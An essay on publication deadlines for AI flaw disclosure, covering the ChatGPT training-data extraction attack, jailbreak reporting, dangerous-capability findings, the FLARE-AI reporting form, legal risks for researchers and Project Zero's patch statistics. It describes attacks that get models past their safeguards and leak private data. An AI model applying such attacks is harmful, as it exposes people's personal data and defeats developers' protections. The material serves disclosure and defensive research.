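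Even a developer that accepts the finding may have no patch to offer. Cattell and colleagues note that fixing a problem in a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. This is the main objection to using software deadlines for model behaviour, because nobody can trace a model's deception of people to a faulty line that an engineer could correct, as they could with a bug in a program.

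The best-known test of the objection came in 2023, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they could get ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data, including real people's contact details. According to the team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one member noticed strange output on 11 July, and the team realised on 31 July that it was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published it 90 days later, on 28 November.

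OpenAI made it harder to repeat the attack. The news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag the requests as violating its terms of service. *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, an article in The Decoder, reports that its writer tried the attack after publication and got no leak through OpenAI's API. But the same model still produced stretches of random text through Microsoft's cloud service, although the writer couldn't confirm that any of it was training data.

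*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between patching an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. The exploit was one kind of request, which OpenAI could block. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised part of its training data and could stop behaving in the way that normally hid this. Completely different requests might expose the same vulnerability. The account also warns that people shown an exploit tend to make the smallest change that stops it. A deadline could encourage this, since blocking a request is much quicker than finding out why the model memorises so much. Project Zero had the same problem with hurried patches, but a software vendor usually knows how to fix the underlying flaw if it takes the time.

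A good reply to the objection is that a publication date can help the public even if no fix exists. Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn people not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards. A hospital deciding whether to train a model on patient records could have acted on that warning in November 2023, whatever OpenAI had done by then. Google defended its 60-day limit on similar grounds in 2010.

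A complete fix would also have taken a very long time, since every model the team had studied memorised at least some of its training data. Others were already close to the discovery. In early August 2023, weeks before OpenAI received the report, several independent researchers had come across the same exploit without realising that the output was training data.

The reply works well when users can protect themselves and the news gives attackers little help. It is weaker for a jailbreak with no lasting fix, because people at risk from someone else's misuse of a model can't protect themselves by using the model more carefully. The public may still benefit from knowing that the safeguards fail, but publishing the prompt is much harder to justify.

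### A disclosure process for every kind of AI flaw

Cattell and colleagues propose testing whether a model does what its developer said it would do, instead of searching for a patchable bug. They start from CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability a number. CVE's definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit, so it excludes many problems with bias or reliability. They suggest a parallel process called coordinated flaw disclosure, in which a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

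The process begins with the model card, in which a developer describes a model. Cattell and colleagues want the card to state the system's purpose, with measurable targets where possible, and its limits, including known problems the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. The maker of an image generator might promise, for example, that its pictures of people in particular jobs will match US demographics. A finder who thinks the model falls short of such a promise submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced.

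The developer first checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether they show a violation of the card. It can reject a report that is out of scope or relies on statistically biased samples. The finder can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may examine confidential company data before ruling. If the report succeeds, the flaw receives its own catalogue number. An automated system can later run the samples against new versions of the model to see whether the flaw has returned.

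People use general-purpose models for things no model card mentions. Cattell and colleagues would therefore bring a use into scope once it became common enough, for instance when a set percentage of users had adopted it. They planned to try the process at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, with real developers responding to reports and independent experts settling disputes. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a similar catalogue for AI flaws, run by a central neutral body.

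The proposal usefully gives the two sides a written standard for arguing about whether a tendency is a flaw. The appeal panel also improves on ordinary software disclosure, where a finder can do little except go public if the vendor rejects the report. But the developer writes the standard, so a company that promises little in its model card leaves outsiders with little to report. Cattell and colleagues concede that some existing cards are too sparse for their process. They also set no time limit for the developer's review or the panel's ruling. They cite the 90 days that Nasr and colleagues allowed as an example of good cooperation, but their own steps would not stop a developer from taking a year. Someone drafting a publication rule could adopt the model card and the panel, and add time limits for the review and the ruling.

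### Dangerous capabilities

An evaluator may find that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks on its own. The model card doesn't help much here, because the capability may result from the model working exactly as its developer intended. A model that is very good at repairing software will probably also be good at finding weaknesses in it, and the developer can't easily remove one skill and keep the other.

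The developer has no repair to make, but it can build safeguards, restrict access to the model or postpone its release. Delaying publication benefits the public if the developer is using the time to do one of these. Otherwise the delay mainly spares the developer awkward questions, while governments and the people who defend computer networks lose time to prepare.

The methods behind the measurement need more protection than the result. A report that a model did as well as experts on a virology test may encourage someone to misuse the model, but it doesn't show them how. Outside bodies already publish such results. Timm and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview can carry out cyberattacks. But the prompts and tools an evaluator used to get dangerous help from a model could remain useful to an attacker as long as a similar model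 is available.

A deadline counted in days from the report does not suit capability findings well. If the model is unreleased, the need for safeguards against outside misuse depends more on its release date than on when the evaluator finished testing. If strong safeguards take a year to develop, as they seem to have for jailbreaks, a 90-day deadline would pass before they were ready, but 90 days is still too long to withhold a result that others need for their own preparations.

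### Evidence that a safety claim is wrong

METR judged that a public Anthropic risk report understated the acceleration of the company's AI development. This kind of finding belongs in a separate category because it may concern a document rather than the model's behaviour, in which case there is nothing to patch. The developer can publish a correction much faster than it can retrain a model, and until it does, regulators and customers may keep relying on the wrong statement.

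The finder should still give the developer a chance to respond, because the finder may be mistaken. Cattell and colleagues explain that someone who reports bias may have tested an unrepresentative sample, and that outsiders may be unable to tell. People who believe a false report lose trust in a system that works, while a real problem remains if the developer wrongly dismisses a true report. The developer may hold data that settles the question, so it needs enough time to check the evidence and point out errors, but not the months that a repair would take. Its right to correct errors doesn't include a veto over publication.

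A finding can also have parts that need different treatment. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor has verified as free of demographic bias, but which turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. They think the developer deserves a chance to fix the model. But members of that group need to know about the bias so they can change how they use the model, and the auditor needs to know so it can test more groups in future. The developer may need months to reduce the bias, but it can immediately stop advertising the model as unbiased.

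FAR.AI's jailbreak tests raised the same problem, since they produced both dangerous details and evidence about how well each company's safeguards worked. Before publication, FAR.AI gave frontier companies the full report so they could correct factual errors and improve their security. The public version gives the number of universal jailbreaks for each model but leaves out operational details that might enable misuse. A publication rule can make this separation explicit. If a new jailbreak disproves a developer's claim about its safeguards, the finder can announce that the claim is wrong once the developer has had time to check the evidence, but keep the prompt private until the longer deadline for jailbreaks passes.

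## Report the finding and start the clock

The confidential period begins when the finder tells the developer, so a publication rule has to define precisely what counts as telling them. Otherwise, a developer that never saw the report, or couldn't reproduce the problem, can later dispute the publication date. The finder can prevent most of these disputes by sending a complete report to the right people and stating the publication date in the first message.

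### Choosing the recipients

A software report should go to whoever will write the fix. Google Project Zero uses the vendor's official security contact and follows the vendor's documented process until the deadline passes. An AI company may have no such contact. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Among companies that build models, only 8% lacked a channel, but about half did not mention AI problems in their policies.

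Even a company with a good reporting channel may exclude the finding. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, but only three accepted them as eligible vulnerabilities. Google excluded them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Some companies that pay nothing for such reports still accept them through a separate channel. The finder should use that channel if there is one, and the clock should run either way. Otherwise a developer could exempt itself from the publication rule by narrowing its reward programme.

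The finder should also read a reward programme's terms before submitting anything. If the terms let the developer decide when findings become public, a finder who accepts them gives up the deadline in exchange for a possible payment.

The FLARE-AI study gives the fullest picture of how AI reporting works now. It compares 12 reporting systems, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by coordinators such as CERT/CC, and by public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts in 32 organisations, including developers that receive reports and researchers who send them.

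Only 3 of the 12 systems let the finder stay anonymous. Nine allow public disclosure, but not necessarily on a date the finder chooses. OpenAI's security form had the fewest required fields, at 4, and CISA's had the most, with as many as 20. Recipients wanted more detail so they could judge reports quickly, while senders wanted shorter forms.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. A finder can't assume that telling one company will alert the others, and therefore has to work out which models are affected. The following division would suit the kinds of finding described earlier:

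| Finding | Who should receive the report | Who else needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Security bug in the product | The developer's security team | Other developers whose products have the bug |
| Jailbreak | The developer's model-safety channel, or its security team if it has none | Every developer whose model the jailbreak works on |
| Tendency of the model | The model-safety channel | Companies that run the model under their own name, if the developer can't reach them |
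| Dangerous capability | A named person responsible for safety, through a secure channel | A government body equipped to hold dangerous details |
| Wrong safety claim | Whoever issued the claim | Usually nobody until publication |

### One form for many developers

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so finders don't have to fill in a separate form for every company. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which fields appear next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can complete up to thirty.

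The finder can then download the report or send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report centrally by default. It produces a machine-readable file that recipients can import into their own records. Several organisations, including CERT/CC and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, helped design the system, and some have committed to receiving reports through it.

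A single submission could give every affected developer the same notice. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* reached OpenAI and Google weeks after the first report to Anthropic. If that first report had included a deadline, OpenAI and Google would have had less time to respond than Anthropic for no good reason.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, helps developers assess them faster or improves coordination. The evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had previously found. They pointed out problems such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team corrected. The form has probably become easier to use, but developers can still ignore the reports submitted through it.

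Sharing a report more widely can also lead to leaks and slower fixes. Google Project Zero normally declines to share its reports with other affected organisations because it has seen both happen. If a jailbreak works on five developers' models, the finder has little choice but to contact all five, but a public database doesn't need the prompt during the confidential period. FLARE-AI is designed to send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. The finder should still check the distribution list before submitting, since a leak can't be undone.

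### Making the report reproducible

A software exploit usually works the same way every time, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Piao and colleagues found five companies that gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI reports. The finder should give the exact prompts and settings, the number of attempts, and the number that produced the problem (for example, 34 of 50), so that the developer has a specific result to test.

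Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the model's version, the way the finder reached it, and the finder's location, which can determine what laws apply. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The name alone doesn't show how the finder reached the model, because people can use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its API, or another company's product, such as the coding tool Cursor. A session identifier helps the developer find the original conversation in its logs.

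The finder should save the outputs, with dates and times, before sending the report. A developer can change a model on its own servers without users noticing, and after the developer blocks a prompt, outsiders may be unable to show that it ever worked. If the finding is that a safety claim is wrong, the finder should save a dated copy of the document containing the claim and mark the exact passage.

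Some evidence should not go in the report. Even possessing child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, is illegal in many places, so attaching an example could be an offence. FLARE-AI stops such reports and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. If the evidence includes instructions for a weapon, a sensible first message would describe the problem in general terms and ask for a secure way to send the rest.

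Silvanovich points out that Project Zero's policy assumes well-written, reproducible reports, and she accepts that vendors may reasonably treat poor ones differently. A publication rule for AI needs a similar condition, but a vague one would let developers stall by repeatedly asking for more detail. The rule could list what a report must contain and give the developer five working days to say that a listed item is missing. If the developer is right, the clock would start when the finder supplies the item. Questions asked after those five days wouldn't change the deadline.

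### Stating the date in the first message

Every report that Google Project Zero sent under its 2025 rules included the sentence "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." A deadline first mentioned after weeks of friendly correspondence will seem like a threat, and the developer will have planned its work without it.

A calendar date is clearer than a number of days. Under a 90-day rule, a first message might read:

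> We are reporting this finding to you privately on 1 December 2026 and will publish it on 1 March 2027, whether or not you have resolved it. We have sent the same report to two other developers. Please tell us by 8 December if any of the required information is missing.

Many forms have no place for a finder's publication plans. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a finder has published, or is about to, to decide what to handle first. Yet of the 12 systems compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected this information. FLARE-AI has a section for disclosure plans, but the sample report in the paper gives the timing as "Short-term (1-30 days)". A finder using a form like this should also write the exact date in the description.

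The clock should start on the day the finder sends a complete report to a published channel. If it started when the developer acknowledged the report, the developer could delay it by not answering. Project Zero's current rule also counts from the report. The finder should keep the sent message and any automatic receipt to prove the start date.

When a finding affects several developers, they should all get the report on the same day and have the same publication date. If the finder learns on day 60 that another company's model is also vulnerable, that company gets only the days left before publication. This is hard on that company, but giving each new company a full disclosure period could postpone publication indefinitely, since a finder who keeps testing may keep finding affected models.

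### Announcing that a report exists

The public can learn that a finder has reported something before the finding itself is published. In its trial of early notices, Project Zero gives only the vendor, the product and the relevant dates. Willis promised to withhold technical details, demonstration code and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw.

The reason for the trial was what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A chipmaker may finish a patch long before the phone makers that use its chips include it in their own updates, and users cannot install it until then. If the phone makers know early that someone has reported a flaw in the chip, they can ask the chipmaker about it and prepare to pass on the fix.

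Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) objects that the notices don't indicate severity, so they may cause needless alarm. It also notes that Google competes with some of the companies it names. Willis accepts that some vendors will get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they can fix, but he hopes people now understand that all complex software has flaws.

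On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, contained 44 open reports, 33 of them to Apple. A separate table listed six flaws that remained unfixed after their deadlines. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the list has exposed Google's delays as well as its competitors'. The list is less useful for measuring the upstream patch gap. For about four in five of the fixed flaws, the first known protected user device is listed as "Unknown", so the list can't yet show whether early notices get patches to users sooner.

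AI has a similar supply chain, since many companies build products on a few developers' models. If a firm that sells software to hospitals saw a notice about the model it uses, it could ask the developer whether its product is affected, or postpone a new feature until the details are out. The notice would also make it harder for the developer to deny having received a report, or for the finder to abandon the deadline quietly.

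Attackers would learn very little from a short notice about most jailbreaks, because they already assume that models can be jailbroken. They would learn more from a notice naming five models that share one jailbreak, because they could infer that a single method works on all of them. Publishing a separate notice for each developer would make the connection less obvious, though someone could still spot the matching dates. Including the kind of finding, such as "security bug" or "model behaviour", would give readers some idea of what to expect.

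Early notices don't suit every finding. If an evaluator finds that a company's safety claim is wrong, a notice that names the disputed document reveals most of the finding before the company can respond. In that case, it would be better to skip the notice and keep the response period short. Even the name of an unreleased model may be confidential, so whether a notice can appear depends on the evaluator's contract.

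### When nobody answers

Some security firms publish at once if a vendor ignores them. modzero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) normally allows 90 days, but the firm publishes immediately if the vendor doesn't respond to several contact attempts in the first 14 days. This resembles Rain Forest Puppy's rule from 2000 and gives vendors a strong reason to respond promptly.

A rule that allows publication after two weeks of silence is too harsh for AI findings that attackers could use. Many AI researchers don't know which reporting channel applies to their case, so silence may only mean that the report went to the wrong team. Publishing a jailbreak at that point would endanger people who had nothing to do with the mistake.

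A better rule would have the finder try a second contact after five working days without a reply from a person, and hand the case to a coordinator after 14 days. The publication date would not change, so the developer could not delay publication by ignoring the messages. If the developer has promised a response time, the finder can cite it. Piao and colleagues found such a commitment in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI problems, compared with 31% of the others.

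A refusal to fix a flaw needs different treatment from silence. Under its 2025 rules, Google Project Zero published the details immediately if a vendor said it would not issue a patch, along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. Project Zero reported that vendors assessed its reports much more carefully as a result. Its 2026 policy no longer lists this as an exception to the fixed date. Publishing immediately would be risky for jailbreaks, because a developer that calls one out of scope may only mean that it won't pay a reward for it, and attackers could still use the prompt.

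### Who could act as coordinator

A coordinator can find the right contact, send the same report to several developers, and vouch for a finder whom a company might otherwise ignore. CERT/CC already does this for some AI flaws. In April 2025, for example, it described two jailbreaks that affected several companies. Finders can use its form to report flaws in any system, and they can remain anonymous. CERT/CC is the obvious first choice for security bugs and jailbreaks.

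CERT/CC is less suited to other findings. Longpre and colleagues list its scope as vulnerabilities, which would exclude a misleading safety report and probably most measurements of what a model can do. CERT/CC also has its own 45-day publication policy, so a finder with a different publication date should settle which one applies before handing over the case. It lists the US Department of Homeland Security and CISA as its issuing authority, which may deter finders who don't want a government-backed body handling their report.

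A government AI institute would be a better place to report dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so its staff could judge a report in that field. A government can also store details that no university or charity should keep, and it can warn the people who defend hospitals or power networks. But governments have their own reasons for secrecy, and an institute may not want to press developers if it depends on them for early access to models. An institute that acts as coordinator should have no power to change the finder's publication date.

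A new body could handle findings that fit neither. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets support a central hub that would collect and analyse AI flaws and share them between organisations. Their employer, HackerOne, runs disclosure and reward programmes for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in more formal reporting. But the proposal addresses a real gap, since developers rarely share reports with their rivals.

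But Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. The hub would also need money from someone other than the developers whose delays it might have to expose. FLARE-AI avoids the storage problem by leaving the report with the finder, but it only delivers reports, so someone still has to telephone a company that doesn't reply.

Until a suitable body exists, a publication rule could name CERT/CC as the coordinator for flaws that attackers can use and a government institute for dangerous capabilities. Finders with evidence that a company's safety claim is wrong usually don't need a coordinator, since they have only one company to contact and no repair to arrange.

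### The finder's legal risk

A finder who follows the procedure perfectly can still face a legal threat from the developer. The best-known example in software is Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems. In July 2005 he planned to show the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. That April, Cisco had fixed the flaw he used. Cisco and Lynn's employer still agreed to cancel the talk, and Cisco had the pages about it torn out of the conference books.

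Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him and the conference, with claims including copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets. He settled the next day and agreed not to discuss the material further. The case shows that a company can have other reasons for wanting silence even after it releases a patch, and why a finder with an employer should get written permission to publish before day 0.

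People who test AI models also usually have to accept the developer's terms of service to get an account, and those terms may prohibit their tests. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited some form of platform abuse, which often included getting around a model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit important research on how easily safeguards fail. They propose a standard addendum that would explicitly allow genuine research.

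A researcher who breaks the terms can lose their account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Suspension may be a more immediate worry than a lawsuit for someone who needs access to test the next model.

Researchers may also face claims under statute. Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibit unauthorised access to computers, and a developer might argue that someone who broke its terms had no authorisation. US copyright law restricts bypassing technical protections, and Longpre and colleagues call its exemptions for research limited. Cohen and Sherrets report that HackerOne has supported a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research and asked the US Justice Department to extend its protections for security researchers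 to people who study AI. So a researcher investigating bias or deception, rather than a conventional security bug, shouldn't assume that existing protections apply.

Developers can reduce these risks with a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, and proposed that AI companies adopt such promises. Safe-harbour clauses have since become common in policies that mention AI problems. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of those policies and 18% of the others.

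HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* provides wording for such a promise. A company that uses it gives good-faith research a limited exemption from any conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. If someone else sues, the company will take steps, on request, to make it known that the research was in good faith. This addresses the conflict that Davidson and colleagues found in the general terms.

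The protection has several gaps:

- It covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A researcher who tests one jailbreak on five developers' models needs five promises.
- It applies to findings reported to the company while its programme is active, so the finder should save a dated copy of the policy before testing.
- It doesn't expressly promise that the researcher's account will stay open.
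- It doesn't expressly protect publication on a date that the company opposes.

A developer that accepts disclosure deadlines could close the last two gaps by adding a sentence on each. Without those sentences, a finder may have permission to do the research but still be unsure what will happen after they publish it.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on frontier AI in seven US states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills place duties on large developers. They create no offence or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

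Disclose.io, which campaigns for the legal protection of security researchers, focused mainly on people who use models to test other systems, and expects the bills to affect them indirectly. Many of the bills require developers to plan for cyberattacks that kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No authorised test comes close to that, but a developer that has to show it is reducing the risk has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

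The same reasoning applies to people who test the models themselves. To check whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a tester has to send it requests that look like an attacker's, and the developer's filters can't detect the motive. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, a definition Disclose.io recommends as an example for other states. The definition only excludes authorised tests from the risk that developers must plan for. It doesn't stop a developer from suspending the tester's account.

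Before testing, a finder can reduce the remaining risk by setting up a separate account, telling the developer about the work where its policy provides for that, and starting a log of every test. If no safe harbour covers the work, the finder should see a lawyer before sending the report, because the report reveals who did the testing and when they intend to publish.

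## Set the length of the confidential period

People who find software flaws have kept the details confidential for periods ranging from 45 days to six months. Too long a period leaves users exposed to anyone who has already found the flaw, while too short a period gives attackers the details before the vendor has a patch.

### Why a vendor left alone patches late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of this choice. In the model, a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, picks the day it will publish a flaw. The vendor knows that day and decides when to release a patch.

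A fast patch costs the vendor more than a slow one, because it has to take engineers off other work. A slow patch exposes users for longer, but the vendor bears only part of their losses, for instance when customers leave. Let t be the day of the patch, T the day of publication, C(t) the cost of producing the patch and H(t, T) the expected harm to users. The vendor chooses t to make this sum as small as possible:

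C(t) + s × H(t, T)

Here s is the share of the harm that the vendor bears. The best day to patch for society minimises C(t) + H(t, T), which counts all of the harm. Since s is less than 1, the vendor gives users' losses too little weight and patches too late.

Publication changes the vendor's choice by raising H. Before day T, only attackers who found the flaw themselves can use it, but afterward any attacker can. Each further day without a patch then causes much more harm, and the vendor's share of that harm grows too.

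Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patch finished on day t costs $8.1 million divided by t, so finishing on day 90 costs $90,000 and finishing on day 30 costs $270,000. Users lose an average of $4,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $36,000 a day if the details are public and there is no patch. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

| Publication date | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Harm to users | Total |
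|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $270,000 | $120,000 | $390,000 |
| Day 20 | Day 30 | $270,000 | $440,000 | $710,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor waits until day 90, when another day's delay no longer saves it more than $1,000, its share of the daily harm. A deadline on day 90 would therefore change nothing. The best day for society is day 45, when another day's delay saves the vendor about $4,000 and costs users the same amount. A deadline on day 45 gets the vendor to patch then, because missing it would cost the vendor $9,000 a day.

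In the last row, the vendor still saves about $20,000 on day 20 by taking one more day, so it lets the deadline pass and patches on day 30. Users are exposed to every attacker for ten days, and the total cost is higher than with no deadline.

Nobody knows these costs for a real flaw, so the model can't produce a number of days. It does show that a shorter period is better when repairs are cheap or secrecy is dangerous, and that a period is too short when the vendor would rather miss the deadline than meet it.

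Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. Publication helps these users immediately, so the best confidential period is usually shorter. But earlier publication can still leave users who can't protect themselves worse off, because they remain exposed while attackers know about the flaw. In another extension, the vendor could choose the quality of the patch. A longer period did not always produce a better patch, since a vendor given more time may start later.

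Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security: Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy*, give a reason for more caution. In their model, announcing a flaw along with its update protects only the customers who install the update, and helps attackers work out how to attack the rest. Forcing a company to disclose flaws can therefore make its customers worse off overall if enough of them don't install updates.

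This problem is smaller for AI models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can update the model for everyone at once. It is much larger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make people replace the copies they already have. A longer confidential period won't solve that, since some of those copies will still be in use a year later.

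### How quickly vendors patch in practice

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested whether publishing a flaw speeds up its repair. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing its patch on a given day while the flaw was secret would have a nearly 5% chance once the flaw was public.

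Such records are hard to interpret because finders decide which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that the four economists had released. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch flaws that were already public. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors gave those priority. After adjusting for severity and other differences, it concludes that vendors took 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws, or 63% longer in a revised model.

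That conclusion seems to agree with the 2010 estimate but adds little support to it. The models fit the data poorly, and the post's interpretation of its result appears to be wrong. In this type of analysis, the positive figure for private reports would normally mean that vendors patched them sooner.

The 2010 estimate also concerns flaws that were already public, whereas a deadline is meant to work before publication, through the threat of it. The Zero Day Initiative's records are better evidence of that threat's effect because they allow a comparison of similar reports from before and after the deadline began.

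Project Zero has the best-known record of getting flaws patched under a deadline. When the team announced its rules for 2020, it said vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported within its deadline policy, according to Security Magazine. According to Schoen (2022), who worked on the team, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw missed its deadline in 2021, though 14% needed the 14-day grace period.

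Project Zero reported 376 flaws from 2019 to 2021, according to SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched*. Vendors fixed 351 and declined to fix 14, and the other 11 were still unfixed. About 5% of all reports went past both the deadline and the grace period.

The averages hide large differences between companies. ThreatDown's *The struggle to reduce bug-fixing time is real* lists the results for individual vendors over the same three years:

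| Vendor | Flaws reported | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Adobe | 19 | 79% | 65 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 90% | 46 |
| Samsung | 10 | 80% | 72 |

Together these seven vendors fixed about 86% of the flaws by day 90 and 96% by the end of the grace period. The 97.7% that Project Zero reported earlier therefore probably includes fixes made during the grace period, which would make it weaker evidence for a strict 90-day deadline.

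It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the deadline. Project Zero kept its deadline at 90 days while the average time to fix a bug fell from about 80 days to 52. Vendors may have responded to years of steady pressure, but they may also have adopted better tools or faster release schedules for other reasons. Every Project Zero report had a deadline, so there is no comparison group.

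Other finders shouldn't expect the same treatment. Project Zero's staff have a famous employer and write reports that vendors can reproduce. ThreatDown notes that vendors take these reports very seriously, while individual researchers complain that they struggle to get theirs accepted. A vendor may fix a flaw reported by Project Zero in 52 days but take much longer over an equally serious one reported by a student. The 52-day average therefore shows roughly what a large vendor can do when it takes a report seriously. This makes it useful for setting a deadline, because a slower response to a student's report reflects the vendor's priorities more than the difficulty of the repair.

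It is much weaker evidence about AI developers, because no comparable record exists of how long they take to correct a model's behaviour.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

A simple formula gives P, the chance that at least one other person finds a flaw during the confidential period:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

T is the length of the period in years, λ is the average number of independent discoveries per year, and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that a discovery is equally likely on any day. If p is the known chance of at least one independent discovery in a year, then λ = −ln(1 − p).

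In 2017, the research organisation RAND estimated the yearly chance of independent discovery from a private collection of exploits for flaws that were not publicly known. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports the figure as 5.7%, which makes λ about 0.059. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so λT is about 0.0145 and P is 1.4%. At that rate, a finder who keeps 70 flaws secret for 90 days each should expect someone else to find one of them.

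The table compares RAND's estimate with two higher rates, both assumed for illustration.

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Over 30 days | Over 45 days | Over 60 days | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, 2017) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 50% (assumed) | 6% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 90% (assumed) | 17% | 25% | 32% | 43% |

At RAND's rate, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which is hardly worth the strain on vendors. If the yearly chance is 90%, the same cut lowers the risk from 43% to 17%.

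The formula is an approximation. Lawfare puts the actual risk in RAND's data at less than 1% for the first 90 days, compared with the formula's 1.4%. Over 14 years, the formula predicts that others will find 56% of the flaws, but CyberScoop reports that the actual figure was 40%. Some flaws are probably much harder to find than others, so the ones that stay secret for years tend to be the harder ones.

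RAND's estimate may also have been too low for this purpose. Ablon's (2017) presentation of the research, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, defines a collision as a flaw that someone else discovers and discloses. This excludes flaws that a criminal or spy finds and quietly uses, which is what a finder worries about most. The collection was also small and came from one group, whose flaws may have been unusually hard to find.

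RAND put the average life of an exploit in its collection at 6.9 years, but some people in the trade doubted that flaws stayed secret that long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied a zero-day flaw to law enforcement, put the average closer to one year. If rediscovery were the only way an exploit's life ended, and it happened at a constant rate, a one-year average would mean about a 22% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. This is probably too high, since a flaw can also disappear when a vendor rewrites the code. But the gap between the two averages shows how uncertain the rediscovery rate was even before AI tools could find vulnerabilities.

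### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

In November 2026 two prominent finders shortened their deadlines, both citing AI as the reason. On 13 November Project Zero announced a policy called "Full X", under which it publishes the details of a vulnerability X days after reporting it. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The policy also drops the separate 30 days for installing patches, so a vendor that could once keep the details private until day 120 will have until day 30 under the 2028 limit.

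Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later and applies to flaws the company finds in other people's software. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, the 90-day period becomes 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Flaws reported earlier keep their old deadlines. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

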